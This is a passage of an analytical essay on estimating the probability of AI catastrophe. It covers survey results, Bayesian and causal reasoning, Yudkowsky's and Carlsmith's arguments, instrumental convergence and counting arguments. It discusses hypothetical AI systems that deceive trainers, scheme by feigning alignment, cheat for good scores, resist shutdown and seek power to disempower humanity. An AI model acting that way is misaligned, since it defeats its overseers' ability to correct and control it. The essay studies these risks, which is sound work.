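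Hanson's argument was mostly about timing. He said the original case for early safety work assumed that AI would become powerful very suddenly and in one place, leaving no chance to act afterwards. He gave that scenario a probability above zero but thought many people overestimated it, and he had heard few other reasons for starting early. Someone could agree with him completely and still expect a catastrophe if people never did safety work.

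According to Bergal, all the interviewees seemed to expect AI to develop without a sudden jump. She had the impression that MIRI researchers expected progress to be fast and possibly abrupt, and that they expected companies that ran into a problem to work around it and release the system again. If MIRI is right about the companies, Shah's baseline includes much less safety work than he supposed.

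Bergal observed that these are largely questions about how people and institutions behave, which economists or sociologists might answer better than AI safety researchers. Shah and Christiano said evidence about how institutions handle such problems could change their minds, and Shah suggested studying how people had dealt with earlier technologies.

### Estimates for different levels of effort

Forecasters can avoid much of this confusion by giving a separate probability for each amount of safety work. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, did so in October 2025 in *Plans A, B, C, and D for misalignment risk*. His probability of AI takeover ranges from 7% under Plan A, which involves the most effort of the plans he considers, to 75% under Plan E, which involves almost no effort.

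The difference is an example of preventable risk, which is the no-safety-work estimate minus the probability of catastrophe with a stated amount of safety work. If "almost no effort" is close enough to none, Greenblatt's estimates imply that Plan A would prevent about 68 percentage points of risk. Christiano's figures of 50% and 15% give a preventable risk of 35 points, but his 15% assumes the effort he expects, which may fall well short of Plan A. Greenblatt's larger difference therefore doesn't show that he has more faith in safety work than Christiano.

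The "stated amount" of work has to include its quality. In an online discussion, one participant guessed that a huge amount of fairly ordinary machine-learning research, done very well and at the right time, would cut the risk of takeover from 50% to 5%. Another replied that the reduction couldn't be that large, because the methods would tend to succeed or fail together and because some of the risk comes from people carrying out the plan badly. An estimate that assumes very good execution leaves out the risk of bad execution.

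Cotra's 2022 essay *Without specific countermeasures, the easiest path to transformative AI likely leads to AI takeover* claims that AI takeover is likely in a world that lacks particular precautions. A company could test its products thoroughly and still lack those precautions. The claim is therefore stronger than one about a world with no safety work at all, because it also covers worlds where people do some kinds of safety work.

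Rob Wiblin interviewed Shah again for a podcast that the careers organisation 80,000 Hours published in June 2026. He summarised a concern, shared by Cotra and the philosopher Joe Carlsmith, that developers could accidentally teach AI systems to deceive people because the feedback they use in training is sometimes wrong. If a reviewer gives high marks to reports that look finished but aren't, a system that produces such reports will score better than one that admits it failed, and training will strengthen the deceptive behaviour. More feedback from the same reviewer would make this worse, so the countermeasure has to catch the reviewer's mistakes.

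Shah, who by then led work on the safety and alignment of advanced AI at Google DeepMind, agreed that developers could easily train a system to be deceptive and that this might even be likely. He doubted that it would lead to takeover, because he expected developers to train systems on tasks that last at most a week or a month. He thought this would naturally produce a system that cheats to get a good score by the end of the task, and taking over the world is a poor way to do that. He admitted that the behaviour might generalise into longer-term aims and that he knew of no argument to rule this out. His argument lowers the estimated probability of takeover without specific countermeasures, but it depends on training tasks staying short.

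In his introduction to the same interview, Wiblin wrote that most people working on AI safety expect AI systems to end up with catastrophically different goals "without a massive effort". This is another baseline, and it includes worlds with a moderate amount of safety work, so the view Wiblin describes implies that moderate work would probably not be enough. Shah disagreed. He had seen no compelling argument that catastrophic misalignment happens by default, but he thought it plausible enough to justify a significant amount of work.

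Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy, considered a future in which the communities working on existential risk from misaligned AI gain essentially no size or influence and produce no highly surprising insights. In *A Playbook for AI Risk Reduction (focused on misaligned AI)*, from June 2023, he wrote that there would still be a "nontrivial chance" of avoiding AI takeover. He therefore preferred to talk about a playbook of useful actions instead of a plan. Starting a company takes a plan, because no company will appear if people do nothing, but he didn't think humanity's survival was like that.

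In Karnofsky's scenario, unlike Shah's, safety researchers keep working. His conclusion is also weaker, since a "nontrivial chance" of avoiding takeover could be 20%, which would leave an 80% chance of takeover. He rejects the view that people will almost certainly fail unless they do something exceptional, but he doesn't reject the claim that the risk is high.

### Bensinger's survey

In May 2021, Rob Bensinger of MIRI ran a survey in which he tried to separate the danger of too little research from the danger of misaligned AI in general. He sent it to about 117 people who worked on long-term risks from AI, and 44 replied. They included researchers at MIRI, OpenAI, Open Philanthropy, Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute and Berkeley's Center for Human-Compatible AI.

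Both questions were about the chance that the future will be drastically less valuable than it could have been. The first covered losses "as a result of humanity not doing enough technical AI safety research", and the second covered losses caused by AI systems not doing what the people deploying them wanted or intended. The median answer was 20% for the first question and 30% for the second, and the means were about 30% and 40%.

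Bensinger defined "not doing enough" in a clarification called Note B. He asked people to compare our future with that of an otherwise very similar world that makes a huge effort. For example, ten thousand top researchers, running as computer emulations of human brains, might work together on technical safety for what feels to them like 200 years, long before anyone builds human-level AI.

Both questions concern the actual future, including whatever safety work people end up doing, so neither provides an estimate of the risk without safety work. The first is about how much of the risk in that future a colossal research effort would have removed. A respondent who answers 20% could believe that the risk without any safety work is 25% or 90%.

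Bensinger included the second question because some people might think that misaligned AI would remain dangerous even after such an effort, and several respondents did. One answered 20% to the first question and 90% to the second, explaining that technical research is necessary but that people need to do much more. Another, who answered 26% and 66%, explained the gap by saying that the builders of powerful AI might apply a solution badly or not at all, that safe systems might lose out to more capable ones, or that the problem might have no solution.

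A few of the answers were very high, and one reader of the results wondered whether some people had answered a different question despite Note B. They might have given the probability of losing most of the future's value if research is insufficient, when Bensinger wanted the probability that research is insufficient and the loss follows from it. Suppose someone thinks there is a 40% chance that research will fall short, and a 50% chance of disaster if it does. The right answer to the first question is then

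0.40 × 0.50 = 0.20,

or 20%, but a person who misread it would answer 50%. Nobody established whether this happened. A reply to the comment mentioned at least one person working on AI risk who sincerely held such a high estimate, though its writer didn't know whether that person had taken part.

The results also depend heavily on who replied. Five of the 27 respondents who gave an affiliation worked at MIRI, and their mean answer to the second question was 80%, compared with about 28% for those at other organisations. Individual answers to each question ranged from about 2% to at least 96%, and many respondents said their own figures were unstable.

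The outcome also covers more than extinction or loss of control. One respondent pointed out that a future far better than the present could still be drastically worse than the best one possible. Shah warned readers not to cite the survey as "experts predict 30% chance of doom from AI". The 30% is the median answer from a small, unrepresentative group, and the question was not about doom.

### From separate estimates to an overall one

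The law of total probability, which the cook used to reach her 11%, turns estimates for different amounts of safety work into one overall estimate. Suppose people will make exactly one of several levels of effort, E₁, E₂ and so on. Then

P(C) = P(E₁) × P(C | E₁) + P(E₂) × P(C | E₂) + …

Each term multiplies the probability of a given level of safety effort by the probability of catastrophe at that level. The example below uses invented figures.

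| Safety work | Chance that people do this much | Probability of catastrophe if they do | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strong | 30% | 10% | 3% |
| Modest | 50% | 25% | 12.5% |
| None | 20% | 60% | 12% |
| **Overall estimate** | | | **27.5%** |

The person who gives these figures thinks catastrophe is unlikely overall, although her no-safety-work estimate is 60%. Her overall estimate can change because of political news, even if she learns nothing new about AI. If several governments pass strict safety laws and she now gives strong, modest and no effort chances of 60%, 30% and 10%, her overall estimate falls to 19.5%, but her no-safety-work estimate stays at 60%. Evidence that alignment is easier than she thought would instead lower the figures in the third column.

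The overall figure is an average of the estimates in that column, weighted by how likely each level of effort is, so it lies between the lowest and the highest of them. But it doesn't show how far apart they are. Somebody who thinks safety work is useless might put the probability of catastrophe at 27.5% for all three levels. He would agree with her about the overall risk but disagree about whether to do safety work, because his estimate of the preventable risk is zero and hers, for strong effort compared with none, is 50 percentage points.

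### Learning that nobody did the work

The law of total probability uses the probability of catastrophe given that nobody does safety work. This can differ from the probability we would get by removing the work and leaving everything else unchanged.

The cook in the earlier example thinks her milk will probably boil over if she leaves the kitchen. If her friend sees her walk out, he may reasonably conclude that the milk is safe, because she wouldn't have left without turning down the heat. But if she has to rush out to take a phone call, the heat is still on. She leaves the kitchen in both cases, but in the first case her leaving is evidence that she turned down the heat.

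The absence of safety work could likewise be evidence about AI. Perhaps nobody does the work because early research showed that alignment is easy. As an invented example, suppose alignment is equally likely to be easy or hard. Without safety work, the probability of catastrophe is 10% if alignment is easy and 90% if it is hard. People neglect the work 40% of the time if alignment is easy, but only 10% of the time if it is hard, because they see more warning signs when it is hard.

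Someone who learns that nobody did the work should now think it 80% likely that alignment is easy, since neglect is four times as common in that case. The probability of catastrophe is then

0.80 × 0.10 + 0.20 × 0.90 = 0.26,

or 26%. Removing the work from the world by imagination provides no such evidence, so alignment is still equally likely to be easy or hard:

0.50 × 0.10 + 0.50 × 0.90 = 0.50.

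The no-safety-work estimate is the 50%, because it concerns what would happen if people didn't do the work. Statisticians who study causes write it as P(C | do(no work)), where "do" means that someone sets the amount of work from outside. The 26% is P(C | no work), which is the probability used in the law of total probability. The 60% in the table can serve as both probabilities only if we can learn nothing about the danger from the amount of safety work, apart from the work's own effect.

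Learning that nobody did safety work can also be worse news than the loss of the work alone. If companies neglected safety because they were racing each other, they probably also cut back on security and rushed their products out.

Bensinger tried to prevent this confusion by asking about an otherwise similar world, and by stipulating that the technology for emulating researchers causes no other changes. Some respondents still struggled to hold everything else fixed. One said that a world with a tremendous technical effort would probably also put far more into governance and ethics, and wasn't sure how to treat that. Another reasoned that a civilisation willing to make such an effort must also accept slower or less competitive AI, which would remove most of the risk. That inference is sensible for a world where people chose to make the effort, but Bensinger had asked about one that differs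 from ours only in its technical research.

A second survey of AI risk researchers, run at about the same time, asked about a world in which longtermists, effective altruists and rationalists put no further work or money into AI safety and governance. Respondents were told to assume that nothing else important changes, including what people believe about how serious the risk is and how easily they could reduce it. This rules out a world where the researchers quit because they had learned that the danger wasn't real.

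## Arguments that catastrophe is the default outcome

People who make the default claim usually rely on a four-step argument that Bostrom and Yudkowsky developed. The first step is only about what can happen, but each of the others has a weaker "can" version and a stronger "probably will" version. An aim counts as unsafe here if a powerful system pursuing it would cause a catastrophe.

| Step | "Can" version | "Probably will" version |
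|---|---|---|
| 1. Intelligence and aims vary independently | A very intelligent system can have almost any aim | None |
| 2. Power serves most aims | Power would help a system achieve most aims | A system with almost any aim will probably seek power |
| 3. Training does not fix aims precisely | Training can produce unsafe aims | Training will probably produce unsafe aims |
| 4. A capable system with unsafe aims prevails | It can defeat the people who try to stop it | It will probably defeat them |

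Bostrom calls step 1 the orthogonality thesis. Gallow's examples in *Instrumental Divergence* are a superintelligence that wants only to dance the Macarena and one that wants only to reshape the Earth into a tetrahedron.

Step 2 is instrumental convergence, the idea that systems with very different final goals would pursue many of the same intermediate ones. Bostrom's list includes survival, keeping one's present goals, greater intelligence, better technology and more resources. Survival is on the list because a system would achieve less of its goal if someone switched it off, whether that goal is making paperclips or calculating the digits of pi.

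If both steps are true, even with the stronger version of step 2, then somebody could build a powerful system with an unsafe aim, and it would probably seek power. This supports the nonzero claim but not the high-risk claim, because neither step is about how often real systems will have unsafe aims. Both steps would still be true if developers gave every system safe aims.

Similarly, nearly all the ways to tighten a piano's strings would make it sound awful, but a piano usually sounds fine after a tuner has worked on it. It would probably sound awful if someone tightened the strings at random.

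The high-risk claim therefore needs a further premise about how AI systems get their aims, or about what happens when developers get them wrong. One candidate, known as the counting argument, is that few of the aims training could produce are safe. Another is that people can't correct a first failure. Speakers often leave out premises like these. Koçak and colleagues found at least one unstated premise behind 76% of the conclusions about AI they extracted from Lex Fridman's podcast.

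### Yudkowsky's case

Yudkowsky's *AGI Ruin* (2022) is a long list of reasons to expect artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI with general abilities like a person's, to kill everyone. He takes steps 1 and 2 for granted and spends most of the list on the other two.

His main evidence for step 3 is human evolution. Natural selection shaped people only to pass on their genes, yet people don't consciously pursue that goal, and they invented contraception once they became capable enough. He stresses that this happened late, after tens of thousands of years in which human behaviour passed on genes fairly well. Then several things that had kept people's behaviour in line with that goal broke down almost at once.

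Yudkowsky argues that "capabilities generalize further than alignment". His explanation is that training corrects an AI system's false beliefs about the world, because they lead to bad predictions, but doesn't correct a wrong aim if the system still behaves well on every training example. When the system later meets unfamiliar situations, its abilities will carry over because they rest on true beliefs, but its good behaviour may not.

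Developers can't train a system on dangerous situations directly, because they would have to let it try to kill people and then penalize it. They have to train it in safe conditions and rely on what it learns to carry over to dangerous ones. Yudkowsky thinks they have no general way to check what aim a system has learned. A system might behave well because it is safe or because it is trying to look safe.

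The one-chance argument concerns what Yudkowsky calls the "first critical try", the first time anyone runs a system able to kill everybody. If that system has unsafe aims, nobody survives to learn from the mistake. He thinks most of the danger comes from having only one chance. If people had a hundred years and unlimited retries, he would expect them to solve the problem. If a textbook of working methods arrived from a century in the future, he thinks people could probably build an aligned superintelligence in six months.

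Yudkowsky's argument differs from Yampolskiy's, which is that safety cannot be guaranteed. Yudkowsky would accept a powerful AGI that did something important and had less than a 50% chance of killing more than a billion people. He thinks developers are not on course to achieve even that.

He also doesn't think companies can just hold back. Chips are widely available and methods keep improving, so he expects five more developers to be able to destroy the world within two years of the first. To prevent this, somebody would have to use AI for a "pivotal act", an action large enough to stop everyone else from building an unsafe system. His deliberately exaggerated example is burning all the world's GPUs, the chips that run AI. He argues that any system capable of a pivotal act would itself be dangerous.

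Yudkowsky's prediction goes further than the default claim. He writes about "the techniques we actually have", so he expects catastrophe despite the safety work people were doing. This is partly because he is pessimistic about people. *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions* (Kraus, 2025) quotes an April 2022 post in which he wrote that humanity wasn't going to solve alignment "or even try very hard". A reader who expects people to try harder could accept everything he says about training and still give a much lower overall probability of catastrophe.

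In 2025 Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, the president of MIRI, published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, which argues for stopping the development of superintelligence. The Argument's *If someone builds it, will everyone die?* reports their claim that AI companies are trying to build AI smarter than humans at everything, and that success would end life on Earth. According to the critical review *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, they argue that training methods like today's would produce systems with preferences very unlike ours, and that once those systems were more powerful than people, they would kill everyone as a side effect of pursuing those preferences.

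### Does almost any aim lead to power-seeking?

Step 2 moves from the claim that something would be useful to a system to the claim that the system will try to get it. Thorstad, in *What power seeking theorems do not show*, and Gallow both treat these as separate claims. Gallow says that being a billionaire might help him pursue his aims, but he isn't at all likely to try to become one, because it would take too much time and might not work. Similarly, if an AI system's only aim were to bring you a quart of milk as soon as possible, gathering resources first would delay the milk.

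Some people reply that a superintelligence could gain resources with little downside. Gallow answers that a downside is something an agent doesn't want, so anyone who assumes the downsides are small is assuming something about the agent's aims. This answer works against someone who claims to know nothing about those aims. It is less convincing for aims like the ones people train systems to pursue, since a superintelligence that could earn a billion dollars in an afternoon would lose little by doing so.

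Gallow tests the step with decision theory. He imagines a superintelligent agent called Sia and gives every possible future, or "world", a number for how much she wants it. The numbers are random. No world has a higher expected number than any other, high and low values are equally likely, and knowing how much Sia wants one world is no guide to how much she wants another. The value of an action A to her is then

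Σ D(W) × P_A(W),

where D(W) is how much she wants world W, P_A(W) is its probability if she does A, and the sum runs over all the worlds. Sia picks the action with the highest value. If there are n actions, Gallow counts one as a "convergent" means if she picks it with probability above 1/n. This is a low bar, since with ten actions a probability of 11% would pass.

If Sia's desires are random, Sia is equally likely to prefer either of two actions. With three or more actions, Gallow finds that Sia is somewhat more likely to choose one whose results are predictable. The value of an unpredictable action is an average over many worlds, and an average of many random numbers is rarely extreme. The value of a predictable action depends on only a few worlds, so it is more often the best option, and also more often the worst. In one example with three actions, the probabilities of choosing each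 are about 38%, 33% and 29%, close to an even split.

He also finds a bias towards keeping Sia's present desires, and another towards actions that leave her more choices later. The second bias can be large. Suppose Sia is offered a different prize each day, and the game ends when she takes one. If there are five prizes, each has a 20% chance of being her favourite, so she waits on the first day with probability 80%. With a hundred prizes, she waits with probability 99%.

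Gallow argues that this preference for further choices, though it looks very much like instrumental convergence, is different from a preference for survival. Suppose Sia can take a safe option that ends the game, or play Russian roulette with a one-in-six chance of death and face the same choice again if she lives. With random desires she will probably play, because most of the possible plans involve playing at least once. He also warns against confusing "more likely" with "likely". People asked for a number between one and a billion are more likely to say 500,000,000 than 456,034, but very unlikely to say either.

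The model's main weakness is the assumption that Sia's desires for different worlds are unrelated. A system that wants paperclips will value a world with a million of them almost as much as a world with a million and one. Extra resources would be useful to it in many situations, and a model with unrelated desires can't represent this. Comparing whole plans can also be misleading. In any pair of plans, each might be equally likely to be the better one, even if nearly all the best plans begin with the same step, such as improving one's technology.

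Other philosophers have questioned different parts of step 2. Southan, Ward and Semler (2025), in *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence*, argue that a rational agent need not preserve its own goals. Goal preservation is the item on Bostrom's list that Gallow finds most plausible. Sharadin, in *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence*, argues that the thesis needs an account of what it means to "promote" a goal.

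Gallow concludes that instrumental convergence contains "some grains of truth" but doesn't by itself make catastrophe the default outcome. He doesn't claim that the risk is low. He thinks that determining the risk requires empirical work on what desires, if any, AI systems are likely to have. He also notes that Bostrom hedged most of his claims and wrote only that "we can begin to see the outlines of an argument".

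### The counting argument

Gallow assumes for the sake of argument that an AI system's desires would be random unless somebody planned them carefully. The counting argument is an attempt to justify something close to this. Many aims would lead a system to perform well in training, but only a few of them are safe, so training will probably produce an unsafe one. The online material for Yudkowsky and Soares's book says that an AI would aim at something other than what it was trained for because "there are many ways to perform well in training."

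Carlsmith gives a version of the argument about scheming, in which a system pretends to be aligned so that it can pursue other aims later. A schemer can have almost any long-term aim, because behaving well during training will help it achieve that aim. A system that isn't scheming needs a fairly specific aim to do equally well in training. In this sense there are more possible schemers than non-schemers.

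Belrose and Pope (2024), in *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*, reply that the same reasoning would prove that neural networks never learn anything general. They use an experiment in which researchers trained a network on 992 addition problems with numbers of up to four digits. There are 100 million possible problems and 19,999 possible sums, so the number of ways to get all 992 right and answer the rest arbitrarily is

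19,999^(100,000,000 − 992),

a number with more than 430 million digits. Almost every one of these ways gives wrong answers to new problems. Someone who counted them would expect the network to memorise its examples and fail at everything else, but networks trained on this task do learn to solve new problems.

Belrose and Pope cite work in which Goldstein and colleagues deliberately produced networks that had memorised their training examples nearly perfectly but did no better than chance on new ones. These networks were often very similar to the ones ordinary training produces, which do well on new examples. Training evidently doesn't pick at random among all the networks that fit the examples.

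In the comments, Steven Byrnes, another AI safety researcher, defended the counting argument. He said a sensible count gives more weight to simple possibilities, because a simple rule leaves more of a network's details free to vary. Addition is a simple rule, so a weighted count predicts the network will learn it. But the simplest aim is very unlikely to be the one developers want.

Byrnes also pointed out that almost any aim is compatible with good performance in training if the system is scheming. A competent schemer would get new sums right, unlike a network that has memorised its examples. This seems to me the better reply, since it explains why success on ordinary tasks is weak evidence against scheming. But it applies only to systems that can plan and deceive over long periods, and Byrnes accepts that the counting argument has almost no force for systems that can't.

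Belrose and Pope also think it is a mistake to picture an AI system as having a slot that training must fill with the right goal. They see a goal as a way of describing a pattern of behaviour. In their view, a system that learns from examples of helpful behaviour will tend to be helpful, and developers can predict a good deal about its goals from its training data. That would make AI much easier to control than the counting argument implies.

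They illustrate this with an imaginary hospital system that generates many surgery plans and picks the one that a second program rates least likely to lead to a lawsuit. They expect that a search through far more plans would find silly ones that fool the second program, such as cleaning the operating theatre forever and never operating. But they see no reason why the system would start blackmailing the hospital's managers.

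Belrose and Pope admit that training data can contain conflicting patterns, and that nobody knows which of them a model will follow in unfamiliar situations, which is where Yudkowsky expects good behaviour to break down. Yet they put the probability of scheming emerging spontaneously at "perhaps 0.1% or less", which is hard to reconcile with this uncertainty. If there were only a 2% chance that they were wrong about how training works, and scheming were 50% likely in that case, the probability would be 1%, ten times their figure. Their estimate also leaves out catastrophes that don't involve scheming.

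### Why counting needs a measure

People can count the same possibilities and get different answers, and a geometry puzzle shows why. An equilateral triangle sits inside a circle, with its corners on the circle. A chord, which is a straight line between two points on the circle, is drawn at random. The puzzle is to find the probability that the chord is longer than a side of the triangle. *Counting arguments in AI safety*, a post from May 2026, works through three methods.

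- Pick both ends of the chord at random on the circle. Turn the triangle so that one corner sits at the first end. The chord is longer than a side if its other end falls on the arc between the other two corners, which is a third of the circle. The probability is 1/3.
- Pick a random radius, then a random point along it, and draw the chord through that point at right angles to the radius. The chord is longer than a side if the point is in the half of the radius nearer the centre. The probability is 1/2.
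- Pick a random point anywhere inside the circle and make it the midpoint of the chord. The chord is longer than a side if the point lies within a smaller circle of half the radius, which has a quarter of the area. The probability is 1/4.

All three methods weight the possibilities equally, but they define the possibilities differently. "At random" doesn't specify a measure, meaning a rule for how much probability each set of possibilities gets. To choose between the answers, we have to know how somebody draws the chord. If they spin a pointer twice to choose its ends, the answer is 1/3.

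For AI, the equivalent of drawing the chord is training. If each possible aim gets a weight in proportion to how likely training is to produce it, then

P(safe aim) = total weight of the safe aims ÷ total weight of all the aims.

Suppose there are 1,000 possible aims and only one is safe. If training is equally likely to produce each one, the probability of a safe aim is 0.1%. But if training is 2,000 times as likely to produce the safe aim as any particular unsafe one, the probability is 2,000/2,999, or about 67%, even though the number of unsafe aims is the same.

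The post's author gave an example from biology in the comments. Of all the DNA sequences that would produce an animal at least as intelligent as a mouse, hardly any would give it legs. Evolution often produces legs anyway because they are useful. Nobody knows yet how hard it is to build a training process that favours "don't kill us" the way evolution favours legs.

One commenter replied that safe aims would be a tiny share of all possible aims under almost any measure, unless somebody put in a lot of specific information. That is probably true, but training does put in a lot of specific information, including human writing and feedback from people, so the question is whether it is enough. The same commenter gave made-up figures in which a random superintelligent network had almost no chance of being friendly, learning from human text raised the chance to about 20%, and further training raised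 it to perhaps 50%. On this view, estimating the risk depends almost entirely on finding out what training does.

A measure for AI aims would have to come from studying how networks learn and testing trained systems, and the evidence is still incomplete. According to the post, counting arguments provide some evidence, but that evidence is weaker the further they are from how developers train systems.

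Safety work also changes how likely a system is to end up with each possible aim. Much of the feedback that steers a system towards safe aims is safety work, so the counting argument is more persuasive for a world without safety work.

### Only one chance

The one-chance argument depends on how likely the first critical attempt is to fail, not on counting aims. Suppose each attempt has a 50% chance of failing, and people could make five independent attempts. The chance that all five fail is 0.5⁵, or about 3%. If the first failure kills everyone, the chance of disaster is 50%. But if the first attempt has only a 1% chance of failing, the risk is 1% even with only one chance.

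The chance that the first critical try fails depends on how much developers can learn beforehand. Shah expects weaker systems to fail in less serious ways and researchers to learn from those failures. *AGI Ruin* argues that some problems will not appear until a system is capable enough to be dangerous, because weaker systems have no real opportunity to defeat their makers. Researchers could try to produce these problems early in a laboratory, but they would have to guess correctly what the problems will be and find solutions that also work on much more capable systems.

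Yudkowsky guesses that around half of the problems will first appear after systems have begun to deceive people. He says he is guessing in ignorance, so his estimate has the same weakness as an unweighted count. Researchers would have far more opportunity to learn if deception were one of the last problems to appear, or if they caught it early, as Shah expects.

He also compares AI researchers to bright young scientists who start out optimistic about a hard problem and become cynical veterans. He thinks AI researchers should become cynical now, because this time nobody will survive long enough to become a veteran. The pattern is a good reason to expect unforeseen difficulties, but not all of them are fatal.

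### Grace's objections

In *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case* (2022), Katja Grace, who founded AI Impacts, looks for gaps in the whole argument for existential risk, or x-risk. She first sets out the argument as three claims: superhuman AI systems will probably be "goal-directed", their goals will probably be bad, and they will be able to overpower humanity.

One argument for the first claim is that people will pay for systems that pursue goals. Grace objects that "goal-directed" is a vague term with several meanings. A system that books a holiday has a goal for ten minutes, and it could be very useful without any longer-term aim. Evidence that companies will build systems like this doesn't show that they will build the kind that might take over the world.

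Grace disputes the second claim, arguing that AI systems won't necessarily develop goals fundamentally opposed to human values. For example, a system's values might differ from ours only as much as one person's differ from another's. Yudkowsky would reply that even small differences have enormous effects once a very powerful system pursues its goals as far as it can. The disagreement is then about both what goals the system will have and how far it will pursue them.

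In *Response to Katja Grace's AI x-risk counterarguments*, Jenner and Treutlein (2022) answer Grace point by point. They argue that existing work already deals with some of her objections and that slightly changing the argument for x-risk removes the rest. They think current alignment techniques are probably not enough to prevent catastrophe. But they don't discuss how hard alignment is or how likely solutions are to appear without any effort from longtermists, and both would be needed to estimate the probability of catastrophe from their reply.

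*Cruxes in Katja Grace's Counterarguments* rates all three of the original claims as likely, but says that changing one's mind about any of them would change the overall estimate. Serious doubt about one claim would therefore undermine near-certainty.

### Reviews of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*

Several reviewers of the 2025 book thought that Yudkowsky and Soares hadn't established their premises. Collier, in *More Was Possible*, complained of examples that don't quite make sense and premises the book doesn't fully explain. *Book Review*, in the Changing Lanes newsletter, argued that the book never shows that a capable AI must come to want things, though a later note acknowledged that an Anthropic experiment suggested this might be starting to happen. *Unfalsifiable stories of doom* objected that the book offers no theory that data could refute.

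These are good objections to near-certainty, but they don't show that the risk is small. Some reviewers recognised this. *Against "If Anyone Builds It Everyone Dies"* includes a joke about writing a rebuttal with a much longer title, roughly that the odds of anyone dying are low but the world will probably face serious challenges that deserve global cooperation.

In *Book Review*, Scott Alexander writes that Yudkowsky and Soares aren't exaggerating to get attention. He contrasts MIRI with "incrementalists", who prefer a moderate, cautious message, and thinks both sides believe what they say. Each side also happens to think its own message is more persuasive.

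The philosopher William MacAskill wrote a critical review of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* and then debated it online. *A reply to MacAskill on If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* argues that it is hard to be more than 90% confident in the whole set of claims behind the optimistic view, which would leave at least a 10% chance that a race to build superintelligence ends in ruin. The 10% figure doesn't quite follow, because one of the claims could be false without everyone dying. If ruin followed in only half of the cases where a claim was false, the minimum would be 5%.

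MacAskill answered that the book doesn't argue for a 10% chance of ruin, and that he wasn't arguing against that claim. He also denied relying on a single plan, and said he favours trying many approaches at once. Someone could in principle believe that the chance of ruin is 10% and that only a global moratorium would lower it, but he knew of nobody who did.

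## Estimates that multiply the steps to catastrophe

An argument in steps yields a number if someone estimates how likely each step is and multiplies the results. This kind of estimate, a decomposition, relies on the chain rule of probability. For steps A₁, A₂, A₃ and so on,

P(all the steps) = P(A₁) × P(A₂ | A₁) × P(A₃ | A₁ and A₂) × …

Every figure after the first assumes that the earlier steps have already happened. Suppose a traveller thinks her train has a 50% chance of being late, and that if it is late she has a 40% chance of missing her ferry. The chance of both is 20%. If she instead used her chance of missing the ferry on an ordinary day, her answer would be too low.

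*Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (Carlsmith, 2021) applies this method to misaligned AI and puts the probability of catastrophe by 2070 at about 5%. Carlsmith worked at Open Philanthropy at the time, but the figures are his own.

### The six premises

Carlsmith worries about AI systems with three properties. They outperform the best humans at some tasks that bring real power, such as scientific research, military strategy or persuasion. They make and carry out plans. They also understand the world well enough to see what they would gain from power over people. He calls them APS systems, for "advanced", "planning" and "strategically aware".

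| Premise | What has to be true by 2070 | Probability | Running product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Timelines | People can build APS systems at an affordable cost | 65% | 65% |
| Incentives | There are strong incentives to build them | 80% | 52% |
| Alignment difficulty | Systems that won't seek power in unintended ways are much harder to build than systems that will, but that still look attractive to deploy | 40% | 21% |
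| High-impact failures | Some deployed systems seek power and do more than $1 trillion of damage in total | 65% | 14% |
| Disempowerment | The power-seeking grows until almost all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% | 5.4% |
| Catastrophe | This loss drastically reduces the value of humanity's future | 95% | 5.1% |

The 65% for timelines is his own forecast, based on expert opinion and other research at his organisation. He doesn't defend it in the report and invites readers to substitute their own. AI has advanced a great deal since April 2021, and a reader who now considers APS systems certain by 2070 would get a total of about 8%.

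On incentives, he expects planning and strategic awareness to be necessary or very useful for many of the tasks people want done. These capabilities might also emerge as by-products of making systems more sophisticated. The remaining 20% covers the possibility that collections of specialised systems perform most tasks without together forming an APS system.

He finds alignment difficulty the hardest premise to judge. He thinks it would be very hard to build a system that is safe in every possible situation, especially when developers select systems by their scores and don't directly control the systems' goals. But the premise only concerns situations a system will actually meet, and people can limit both those situations and the system's abilities. He finds it plausible that penalising visible power-seeking during training would help a lot. A dangerous system must also seem worth deploying,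 either because it deceives its testers or because it is so profitable that its makers accept the risk. He considers deception possible but fairly specific, and he expects people to be looking for it.

If alignment is that difficult and the incentives are that strong, he thinks somebody will probably deploy a dangerous system. Less responsible developers would go first, and others would feel pressure to follow. He still gives a 35% chance of avoiding high-impact failures, because by then people should have seen a good number of "warning shots", smaller failures that reveal the danger, and because companies and governments have strong reasons to avoid trillion-dollar mistakes. A trillion dollars is roughly the damage from six Hurricane Katrinas, and one estimate puts the cost of Covid-19 to the United States far higher, at $16 trillion. A terrible accident could therefore satisfy this premise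 without coming close to ending human control.

The 40% for disempowerment reflects that gap. A power-seeking system might need money, computing hardware, factories and human help, and would have to get them while people tried to stop it. A frightening failure could lead to product recalls, new laws or even a worldwide ban. Carlsmith points out that nuclear accidents contributed to large cuts in nuclear power use in countries like the United States. But he also says correction could fail because AI might improve too fast for anyone to learn from the failures, or because safe methods might cost so much that cautious developers fall behind. Misaligned systems might also behave well for years after deployment, until open power-seeking becomes worth the risk.

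He thought least about the last premise, which would be false if, for example, the AI systems that took over created a good future. Anyone who counts every permanent loss of human control as a catastrophe can leave this premise out, which raises the total slightly, to 5.4%.

### How much the 5% can move

Carlsmith would add a percentage point or two for power-seeking scenarios that don't fit the premises. For instance, somebody might deploy a dangerous system by accident, or build one out of scientific curiosity without a strong incentive to do so. He doesn't include deliberate misuse of AI.

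When he tried low and high figures for the premises, the overall probability ranged from about 1% to about 40%. His central estimate moved between 1% and 10% depending on his mood and what he had been thinking about. In May 2022 he added a note that his estimate had risen above 10%, but he gave no new figures for the premises, so it is unclear which of his beliefs had changed.

He also tried a version with three premises. He kept the 65% for timelines and assigned 35% to alignment difficulty and 20% to the claim that misaligned systems then disempower people on a catastrophic scale. The product is again about 5%. The 35% is lower than his earlier 40% because the new estimate doesn't assume strong incentives to build the systems. The match between the two versions is weak evidence for the result, because he already knew the first answer and tried to keep his figures consistent.

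### Converting it to an estimate without safety work

Carlsmith's 5% estimate already takes into account efforts to prevent catastrophe. His figure for alignment difficulty allows for decades of research, and for testing, regulation and legal liability that would discourage reckless deployment. His figure for high-impact failures allows for people responding to warning shots, and the one for disempowerment allows for the world getting "its act together" after a disaster.

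A no-safety-work estimate would need higher figures for all three. As an illustration, with invented numbers that are not Carlsmith's, raise alignment difficulty to 80%, high-impact failures to 90% and disempowerment to 70%. The total becomes

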